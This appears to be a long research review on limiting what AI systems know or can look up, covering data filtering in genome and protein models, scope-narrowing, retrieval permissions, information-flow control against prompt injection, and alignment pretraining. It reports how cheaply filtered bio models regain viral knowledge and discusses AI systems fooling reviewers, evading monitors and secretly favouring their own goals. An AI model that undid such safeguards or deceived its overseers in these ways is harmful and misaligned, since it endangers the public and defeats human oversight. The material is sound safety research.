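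If each of 1,000 words could equally well have taken either of two forms, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible vocabularies, and a learner can't work out the right one by reasoning alone. But related evidence narrows the choice considerably. Someone who knows Spanish, for example, can guess the meaning of many Italian words. Withholding a body of facts therefore keeps a learner from inferring them only if the learner also lacks the facts related to them.

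Drexler thinks the limits on what a system could infer will sometimes be clear, but "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" when the system has samples of everyday knowledge about the world. He also warns that combining safe specialist systems could produce a dangerous one. Circuit design and strategic planning both involve finding means to an end, and he sees no sharp line between them, so a system could follow his template exactly and still be unsafe.

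### From narrow knowledge to narrow tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described general intelligence as a property of a whole collection of AI services, each performing particular tasks. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can eventually cover almost any task without a single all-purpose agent. He calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

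Drexler no longer thought that a narrow task required narrow knowledge. His example was machine translation, where knowing a lot about the world can improve the translations without giving the system any other task. This is a considerable change from 2015, because it leaves the system's knowledge of the world unrestricted. The translator's safety then depends on its task and on who uses it. Drexler also listed ways AI services could go wrong, including helping people build dangerous agents and empowering bad actors.

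After the release of GPT-4, he revisited the 2019 report. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialization easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a role with prompts or fine-tuning. He also conceded that language models had weakened his argument that general systems would be more complicated to build. He still considered a single powerful agent riskier than a group of task-focused ones, but those task-focused agents could now be general models in narrow roles.

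### Biology models without viruses

Models of DNA and proteins are a good test of whether narrow training makes a system safe. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string drawn from four letters. A model trained to predict missing or upcoming letters learns patterns that distinguish working sequences from random ones. If it is trained only on such strings, it can't hold a conversation and has no information about politics, so by Drexler's 2015 standard it is close to an ideal specialist.

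A narrow model can still be dangerous within its specialty. Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026) reports on one such use. A malicious user can supply the goals and the knowledge of the world that the model lacks, so narrow training does more to prevent a model from acting harmfully on its own than to prevent misuse.

Some developers have responded by leaving part of the specialty out of the training data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to NVIDIA, which helped develop Evo 2, they kept the viruses that infect bacteria. The exclusion seems to have worked at first. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the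 excluded viruses, and that testers who tried to get viral proteins from it got sequences the developers called "effectively random".

The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left many viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. Maiwald and colleagues report that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of biological models other than language models had any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

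The exclusion in Evo 2 has not proved durable. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that the 7-billion-parameter version regained an ability to model the excluded viruses after less than an hour of further training on one chip, and that it already had some relevant knowledge before that training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* also found that further training improved Evo 2's predictions, including for viral sequences not used in that training. However, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if the viruses had been left in, so these results don't show how much of the lost ability it recovered.

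### Filtered and unfiltered protein models compared

Maiwald and colleagues (October 2026) solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The researchers defined six tiers of proteins to exclude, each contained in the one before:

- Tier 0: all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms
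- Tier 1: all viral proteins
- Tier 2: proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- Tier 3: proteins from viruses that infect humans
- Tier 4: proteins from viral pathogens of concern
- Tier 5: proteins from influenza A

The researchers trained filtered models on the first four tiers and used the other two to divide the test sequences. One test measured how well a model filled in hidden parts of a protein. Another compared a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The third checked whether a model's internal activity revealed which distant parts of a protein's sequence touch when it folds.

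Excluding viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and had almost no effect on their performance on other proteins. The loss on viral proteins was larger in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 and 0.231, respectively.

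But the declines were very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's decline in performance at filling in viral proteins. On mutations, they were the only family with a clear decline, and the influenza family hardly changed. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so performance there had the furthest to fall. A test average can therefore hide that filtering did very little for some viruses.

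When the researchers excluded only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families. This fits Drexler's view of contingent facts, since the models generally needed a family's own sequences to do well on it. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins still closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral mutation tests and 33% on another.

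### What recovery costs, and how it scales

Further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case was restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in viral proteins, which took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). This would take 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the mutation predictions took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly $16 to $23 at the same rate. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

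The compute needed to catch up rose with model size, from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs for the two smallest models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. They also note a conflict with Rathi and Radford, who found that larger language models needed less further training to catch up as a share of pretraining, whereas in the protein models that share grew with size.

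The two groups may disagree less than it appears. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the share could fall even if the amount of text needed for recovery stayed the same. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text. But this difference in method can't explain the whole disagreement, because Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens directly and also found that document filtering did not become more durable as models got larger.

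The protein results are also less clear for the largest models than the dollar figures suggest. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, but it uses 4.1 times as many operations per token as the 650-million-parameter model. The smaller model could process the same amount of data with 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs, and it needed 4.1 to 4.6. The larger model may therefore have needed more compute only because of its size, not because it needed more data. The data needed did increase by a factor of about two to four between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

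Recovery may not take much technical skill either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biology models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. It also considers general coding agents working with specialist biology models. This is a version of Drexler's worry about combining specialists, except that the coding agents already have broad knowledge.

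### Narrowing a general model to one task

A company that wants an AI system for a single task can start with a general model and train it to refuse all other requests. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared ways of doing this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They usually trained on 2,048 examples of permitted requests and 2,048 of forbidden ones. In one experiment, they restricted a model to mathematics and running simple programs. The table gives the percentage of requests each method refused.

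| Method | Permitted requests | Forbidden requests, kinds used in training | Forbidden requests, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breaking | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 4 | 100 | 93 |

Telling the model to stick to its task was not enough. Fine-tuning gave the best performance on the permitted task but let through nearly half of the new kinds of forbidden request. Yunis and colleagues found that, across all their experiments, fine-tuning worked best when the forbidden examples were varied, and circuit breaking did better when they were not.

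In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested written instructions on a larger scale. They gave 20 open-weight models 21 roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, and asked questions outside each role. On average, the models refused 88% of plainly irrelevant questions but only 29% of those disguised to look relevant. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused only 4% of the disguised questions. A model from Mistral refused 76% of them but also turned away 27% of legitimate requests. Newer systems may well do better, since these models are more than a year old and adding reminders to the prompt helped them considerably.

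Yunis and colleagues mostly trained their models to reply that they could not answer, which would not restrict what the models know even if they refused perfectly. Fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity only near the end of a prompt, and the researchers think this leaves gaps for an attacker to exploit. Circuit breaking changed it throughout the prompt and resisted hostile prompts better. This kind of narrowed model suits a shop that doesn't want its assistant to write poetry, but it is as weak as refusal training against someone who has the weights.

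Pruning goes further by deleting parts of a model that a task doesn't need. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, pruned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then briefly trained it on Python code to repair the damage. For a given size and amount of data, this produced a better Python model than training one from scratch or training one to copy a larger model. But after the repair, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. So the model's knowledge of Python doesn't seem to occupy a separate region that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

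In small artificial networks, the researchers could often partly recover a skill they had tried to prune away. Extra training that pushed whole neurons toward zero made the removal much more thorough. They did not test how much knowledge the pruned Llama model retained about subjects other than Python. So far, pruning has proved an efficient way to make a small model, but it has not been shown to remove knowledge reliably.

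### Why general models displaced narrow ones

Michaud and colleagues observe that the most capable AI systems in any field are now general ones. Models for a particular field are usually general models with some extra training. One likely reason is transfer, where learning one subject helps with another.

Researchers demonstrated an extreme case with an artificial puzzle. A network received a string of 0s and 1s and had to determine whether the number of 1s in 16 fixed positions was odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained only on this puzzle solved it within 2 billion examples. Of 40 other networks that also trained on four easier puzzles, each using four of the 16 positions, 27 solved the full puzzle. These networks could presumably compute the four smaller answers first and then combine them. A developer who had removed the easier puzzles as irrelevant would have made the target skill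 practically impossible to learn.

Michaud and colleagues describe the puzzle as fairly contrived, and some real tasks need much less breadth. A self-driving car doesn't need to be trained on a large part of the internet. Rathi and Radford found that two small models trained on educational web pages, totaling 122 million parameters, identified medical words better than a more general model about three times the size. The protein models didn't need data on viruses to do well on other proteins. But breadth has also helped in biology. The first Evo model was trained on bacteria and their viruses, while Evo 2 was trained on all domains of life, and NVIDIA says Evo 2 outperforms more specialized models.

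The other reason is cost. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and $20,000 to adapt to each task, while a good narrow model costs $2 million. (These figures are invented.) For *n* tasks, the totals in dollars are

general: 100,000,000 + 20,000 · *n*

narrow: 2,000,000 · *n*

The general model becomes cheaper at the 51st task. A widely used assistant handles far more tasks than that, including many that its developer never planned for. A company with only one task can adapt somebody else's model instead of paying the $100 million.

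Companies can save money by pruning a general model, or copying it into a smaller one, for a single job, since a coding assistant that also stores Roman history and recipes takes more computation than its users need. But they have little commercial reason to pay for checking which other subjects the smaller model still knows.

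## Limiting what a system can look up

Filtering virology out of the training data, or training a model on one line of work, limits only the knowledge in the model's weights. Many assistants also search files and the web while they work, and these searches can bring the missing information into the model's context. Organizations can also restrict what an assistant can look up. These limits need no training, and an administrator can change them in minutes.

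### How a document gets into the prompt

Before a user asks a question, retrieval software collects the documents, cuts them into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. When the user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's.

One common measure of similarity multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If each list has only two entries and the query is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, one at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The software copies the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt beside the user's question, and the model reads the whole prompt before answering. An agent, a model that can act by calling other software (its tools), may search many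 times during a task and choose each query based on what it has just read.

An organization can leave a document out of the index, but then nobody can retrieve it, including the people who need it. It can instead index the document and have the search skip it for users who lack permission to read it. For the web, it can choose which tools and sites the agent may use. A list of permitted sites follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice, but it blocks most of what makes web search useful.

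An agent's memory between tasks is easier to overlook. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) warns that without labels on stored items, the system can't distinguish one user's preferences from a group's sensitive working methods, so information leaks between sessions by default. Drexler's proposal to restart the system from a saved copy for every task would prevent this, but many people want an assistant that remembers their last conversation.

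### Files that people could already open

An assistant can search with its own permissions or with those of the person asking. If it uses its own account, which can open every file, anyone who can ask it questions can effectively read every file. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, avoids this by retrieving only what the user has permission to view.

That rule works only if the permissions are right. *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, reports that some staff in the government's 2024 trial of Copilot reached documents they should not have had permission to access. Copilot had brought up sensitive material that colleagues had not classified or stored properly. One agency's representative blamed poor management of its shared files and said it was "not a Copilot issue".

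The representative was right about the cause, but Copilot made the old mistakes matter more. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists typical ones, such as sites shared with a whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Before such assistants, a curious employee might have needed many hours to find a badly stored salary list, and most never tried. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that permission systems relied on this difficulty, that agents "don't get frustrated or tired", and that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees. But Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents and Bargury named no cases, so the Australian trial is better evidence.

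A different kind of failure came to light in Microsoft's Copilot in February 2026. Organizations can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. An error in Microsoft's code let Copilot Chat summarize such emails when they were in a user's own drafts or sent items. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). Even if that is right, an organization that wanted to keep the text from the AI system itself would have had reason to object.

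### An open-book exam

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether retrieval undoes filtering. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers that had served as examples for their filter and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers then gave the exam in a closed-book version, with only the questions, and an open-book version that included the abstracts.

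The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models had never learned the facts, but their general biology was good enough to follow an abstract. Models that also had circuit breaking did badly even when the answer was in the context. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, since filtering keeps facts out of the weights and circuit breaking hinders the use of facts in the context.

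No model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the relevant text. Fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, and the abstract in the prompt then supplies the information that filtering had kept out of the training data. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because the user controls both the weights and the context. Keeping knowledge out of the weights offers little protection against someone who has the right document or can find it with a search.

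The exam is easy, though, because each question came with the one abstract that contained the answer, and the question writer aimed for answers that any reader could find there. It doesn't test whether a filtered model could search for the right papers, notice which ones contradict each other, or plan laboratory work from them. A model with little background in virology may be much worse at these tasks than one trained on thousands of virology papers.

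### Does a searchable fact matter?

O'Brien and colleagues respond to their own result by arguing that if a model can find a harmful fact with a search tool, a person can do the same without the model, so the model probably adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact on a single page, but less so for information scattered over hundreds of papers, where the work is in finding and reading them. The salary lists in badly managed file systems were also open to anyone willing to look, yet an assistant that could search without getting tired still made a difference.

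Safety researchers disagreed about the same question in 2026, after an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse explained why the company had decided against relying on filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only the most directly relevant text had made little difference to what models could do, and expected filtering to help even less as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering what the tools return, the employee said, but this hadn't provided enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs.

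One participant in the debate made the argument more general. Even if a filter removed every trace of the dangerous subject and damaged nothing else, an agent could still find the material on the web and reason about it in its context. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to do so or monitor it, and a developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

This argument assumes that monitors and refusals work reliably, but both fail some of the time. A filtered model has to look up what it would otherwise remember, which leaves a record of searches that a monitor can inspect. A filter can therefore be worth having even if it would be redundant beside a perfect monitor. The argument also assumes that somebody is monitoring, which nobody can do for a downloaded open-weight model. Filtering is one of the few safeguards available for such models, though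 a limited one, because the person who downloads the model can also connect it to a search engine.

Others objected to the evidence. A researcher who had worked on *Deep Ignorance* asked how thorough Anthropic's filters had been, whether the tests resembled textbook exams or real tasks, and whether the company had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The remark about tools was also an untested prediction. Another participant pointed out that the argument concerns help for human attackers. A model's ability to sabotage its developer's work or evade monitoring may depend more on what it can do unaided, and the developer controls its searches in that case. So the case for filtering is weakest for public facts in a closed model with good monitoring, and stronger where information is hard to find or where the model itself is the threat.

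### Databases for trusted users

A filtered model's ability to use documents can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could keep dual-use knowledge in databases and let the model search them only for trusted users. The model would then retrieve relevant virology papers for a vaccine researcher but not for an anonymous user, even though both would be using the same weights.

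Limiting what a model can look up is the closest AI equivalent to Ward's compartment. The provider gives a person access to one body of documents, logs what the model retrieves and can end the access the same day. Removable modules would give similar control over knowledge in the weights, but adding a paper to a database requires no training. The drawback is that the model has to work from whatever the search returns, without broad familiarity with the subject. For users who need that familiarity, the *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested making a second model by training the filtered one further on the removed text.

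### No read up, no write down

Permissions determine what a system can read but not what it does with the text afterwards. Computer scientists working for the US military faced this problem in the early 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share computers. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out two rules in 1973:

read only if level(user) ≥ level(document)

write only if level(document) ≥ level(user)

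The first rule, "no read up", stops someone working at Secret from opening a Top Secret file. The second, "no write down", stops someone working at Top Secret from saving anything to a Secret file. The second rule is mainly a guard against programs. A user may be trustworthy, but a program running in her session could copy what she reads into a file that others can open, either because of a fault or because a spy designed it to. If she wants to write an ordinary memo, she logs in at a lower level, where her programs can't reach the Top Secret files.

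An AI agent is more like the program than like Ward, because its developers can't fully verify what it will do and an attacker can influence it through the text it reads. "No read up" restricts knowledge in the sense used so far, while "no write down" restricts how a system passes on information it already has.

Information-flow control generalizes both rules. Software labels every piece of data, keeps the label attached as the data moves, and checks it before anything leaves. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a secrecy label can be the set of people allowed to read an item. Anything derived from two items is labeled with the people who appear in both sets. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is in the message's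 set.

These labels protect an organization's own secrets. They do nothing about a dangerous paper on the public web, because everyone may already read it.

### One secret document

Suppose Ward's laboratory gives its 200 employees an agent that follows these rules. Forty employees work on the sensor project, twelve are on the SALTMARSH list for the spy's recordings, and nine are in both groups. Ward asks the agent to draft the laboratory's weekly newsletter, and it searches for material.

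| The agent reads | People allowed to read that item | People allowed to read what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Building calendar | 200 | 200 |
| Project schedule | 40 | 40 |
| Notes on the SALTMARSH recordings | 12 | 9 |
| Fire safety manual | 200 | 9 |

The agent then writes a paragraph about Thursday's fire drill and tries to send it to all 200 employees. The software blocks the message because only nine people may read anything the agent now writes. The paragraph contains no secrets, but the software can't verify that, because every word in a language model's context may influence every word it produces. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes tracking labels precisely through such a model as an open challenge. For now, the software has to apply every restriction on the model's input to all of its output.

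Reading more harmless documents doesn't help, because each new item can only shrink the set of readers or leave it unchanged. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that no sequence of further reads can lift a block of this kind. If Ward next asks the same agent to order sandwiches from a café outside the laboratory, the software blocks that too. And if the agent saves its draft for next week, the draft has to keep its label, or the secret could leak through the agent's memory.

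### Keeping the agent from reading too much

The simplest remedy is to start again with an empty context, as Ward does when she logs in at a lower level. Researchers have looked for remedies that keep the work in progress.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES that can hide restricted text from the agent's main model. When a tool returns something that would tighten the label, the software stores it under a placeholder name and shows the model only that name. If Ward wants to forward the SALTMARSH notes to a colleague on the list, the model can tell the email tool to send the item stored under that name without reading it. The software inserts the real text, checks its label against the recipient and leaves the label on the rest of the work unchanged. This design follows need to know more closely than the basic rules, since many tasks require an agent to move a document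 but not to read it.

When a task depends on the contents of hidden text, FIDES can pass the text to a separate model that has no tools and may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so an organization may decide to let it through. It would also have to track the number of questions, because 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Even without any answers, someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would stop the agent from doing almost anything visible after reading a secret.

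APPA, a system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets the agent open a temporary branch of its work to read a restricted document. The branch takes on the document's tighter label, returns an answer from a short list of permitted ones and disappears, so the main line of work keeps its original label. When APPA blocks an action, it also shows the agent what could make the action acceptable, such as a human's permission for that one message or an approved program that removes the secret parts. APPA checks labels both before and after a tool runs, because a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step would otherwise send the email before the label changed.

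### What the labels cost

Most measurements come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Researchers built it to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Systems such as FIDES defend against this by giving data a second label, for integrity, that marks it as trusted or untrusted, and by blocking important actions that untrusted text could have influenced. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack, first without and then with the rules enforced.

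| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 → 37.0 | 63.5 → 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 → 73.0 | 50.0 → 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 → 37.5 | 65.0 → 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 → 20.0 | 63.8 → 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules cut the share of tasks the ordinary agent completed from 84% to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the rules on, so hiding text recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. The rules stopped every real attack, whereas 152 had succeeded against the unprotected agent. Part of FIDES's loss came from GPT-4o, an old model, getting confused by the placeholder names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

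These losses are weak evidence about the effects of secrecy, because in this evaluation FIDES hid text only when it was untrusted, never because it was secret. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the integrity rule forbids. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) report a similar pattern for a system that keeps labels on whatever an agent stores between tasks. In later tasks, the agent sees a description of each stored item, and the software fetches the item itself, with its label, only when a step needs it. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks without the rules and 29.0% with them. On a version with linked tasks, enforcing the rules lowered the figure to 35.3%, compared with 62.5% without them. The integrity checks caused most of the loss in both cases.

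Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is. People don't let an unprotected agent make payments unsupervised, and products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before important actions. The fairer measure is how many tasks an agent finishes without asking anyone. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3% of tasks alone. Adding labels, so that it had to ask only when an action broke a rule, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning, reached 59.1%.

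Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for an untrusted document once, instead of approving ten actions that depend on it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for secrets. They thought a person should judge each message separately, because whether sharing private information is acceptable depends heavily on the situation. An agent that handles many secrets would therefore still interrupt people often.

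*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on secrecy alone. The researchers studied personal assistants that hold someone's private records and deal with outsiders who want them. One earlier defense gave the model detailed instructions for checking consent. With these instructions, the model leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items under the attacks the defense was designed for, but 43.8% to 75.6% under new ones. Shim and colleagues conclude that a model can't reliably guard information when the attacker helps write the text the model bases its judgment on.

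Their own system, FlowSeal, labels each record by its source and checks every outgoing message in software that the model can't bypass. Leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. That loss is much smaller than the one the integrity rules caused, partly because FlowSeal doesn't treat everything the assistant writes as secret. A separate model, which isn't given the conversation, compares each outgoing message with the protected records and can let it through. This would solve the problem of the fire-drill paragraph, but secrecy again depends on a language model's judgment, although this model is harder for an attacker to influence.

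## Withholding knowledge about people, AI and testing

Labels, permissions and virology filters mainly guard against misuse by people. A developer can also withhold information that would help a model misbehave on its own, which is why Casper's list of subjects to consider removing included human psychology. Other researchers have studied what models learn about AI systems and how developers test them.

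### Systems that cannot model people

AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case for withholding knowledge of people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean a system's learned picture of how people think or judge, such as an accurate prediction of whether a person would approve of some outcome. Many plans for safe AI depend on human models because people's wishes are too complicated to write down as rules, so the system has to learn them from what people say, choose and approve of. But a system can win people's approval for something they wouldn't want on reflection.

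One example is an AI system that designs a city's public transport. Engineers first run it on an invented city, and it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments. If the system knows nothing about people, the engineers' good impression is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that appeals to the engineers.

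Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of the designs a system might produce are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If the system has learned which flaws the engineers overlook, so that they approve 60% of its bad designs, the chance that an approved design is good falls to 0.18 / 0.66, or about 0.27. Their approval is now much weaker evidence, even though they are as careful as before.

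Keeping the system ignorant of people doesn't entirely remove the problem. If engineers keep adjusting a system until its designs look right, they may select one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers make a change and not throughout the system's search for a design.

The argument also applies to behavior that nobody planned to inspect. Breaking into a secure computer, hiding the evidence and manipulating the staff are much easier for a system that can predict what people will overlook and how they will react. Programming mistakes are also more dangerous. A mistake that makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal does more harm when the goal concerns human preferences than when it concerns abstract puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry, more speculatively, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself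 be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict people, who pursue goals, might develop parts that pursue their own goals. They think the second risk is small.

They also acknowledge that withholding this knowledge has drawbacks. A system that can't learn what people want needs someone to specify each task completely, and written specifications usually leave out things people care about. Some tasks can't be separated from people. A transport system is for passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Even if a system solved a task unrelated to people, such as proving theorems, somebody would still have to use the solutions to improve the future.

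Critics also object that people could no longer safely oversee how the system thinks, because a system is likely to learn about the people who inspect and correct its reasoning during training. A developer may therefore have to choose between close human oversight and a system that doesn't understand humans, and it isn't obvious which is safer.

Language models are about as far from this ideal as a system can be, because they learn by predicting what people write. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The existing systems closest to the ideal are probably models of proteins and DNA.

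### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, made a similar proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer would train a powerful system only on abstract problems in these subjects and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The proposal resembles Drexler's metered curriculum, but its main purpose is to keep the system from learning about people.

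Hubinger judged all eleven proposals by the same four criteria. The two safety criteria are whether people would be happy with a system that pursued its training goal, and whether the trained system would actually pursue it. The two criteria about competition are whether the training is practical compared with other ways of building advanced AI, and whether the finished system can do the work people want from it.

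A STEM AI system that reasons only about engineering might still design a second AI system that reasons about people, so restricting the first system to engineering isn't enough. It also can't do jobs that depend on understanding people, such as teaching or managing a company, while a rival's general system can do both those jobs and science.

The competition problem has worsened since 2020. As Michaud and colleagues observed, the most capable systems in any field are now general ones. Language models also learn much of their science from papers and textbooks, which reveal a lot about what persuades scientists. A developer could remove novels and psychology journals from the training data and still end up with a system that knows how to write a convincing paper.

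### Text about dangerous AI

Models also learn about AI from their training text, which includes novels about machines that turn on their makers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. When a developer asks a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may use this material to predict how an assistant would behave. If most of the material describes dangerous systems, the model may act like one. The researcher Alex Turner discussed this possibility in 2025 under the name self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims that conflict with what people intended. If the theory is right, safety researchers' warnings contribute to misalignment.

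Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. The first was that project's unfiltered model, trained on the usual amount of text about AI. For the second, they used a keyword list to remove general discussion of AI and unflattering portraits of other non-human minds, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the pretraining text. The third and fourth trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents, such as mock news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behaved well.

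The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the invented documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

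| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Bad examples had a small effect, and none on scenarios without matching documents.

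Because each scenario has two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, so it doesn't show that ordinary internet text gives a model a strong preference for misbehavior. The gap between the unfiltered model and the filtered one, which was trained on almost no text about AI, is better evidence for the theory.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the unfiltered one, which the simple version of the theory wouldn't predict. The researchers suggest that a model with a clear picture of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. In other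 runs, they added the bad examples only late in training, and the harm lasted.

Good examples also worked when they were added late. A model given them only in the last 1% of its training before it became an assistant ended up choosing the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one given them throughout. This makes the method much cheaper than filtering, because a developer can apply it to an existing model. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points with added good examples and by about 1 point with filtering.

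The good documents often show an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so they add to the model's knowledge of misbehavior. The filtered model probably knew too little about such situations to have learned how to handle them. This result lends some support to RogerDearnaley's 2023 suggestion to keep the bad examples and label them as bad, and to O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of why filtering works on facts but not on conduct.

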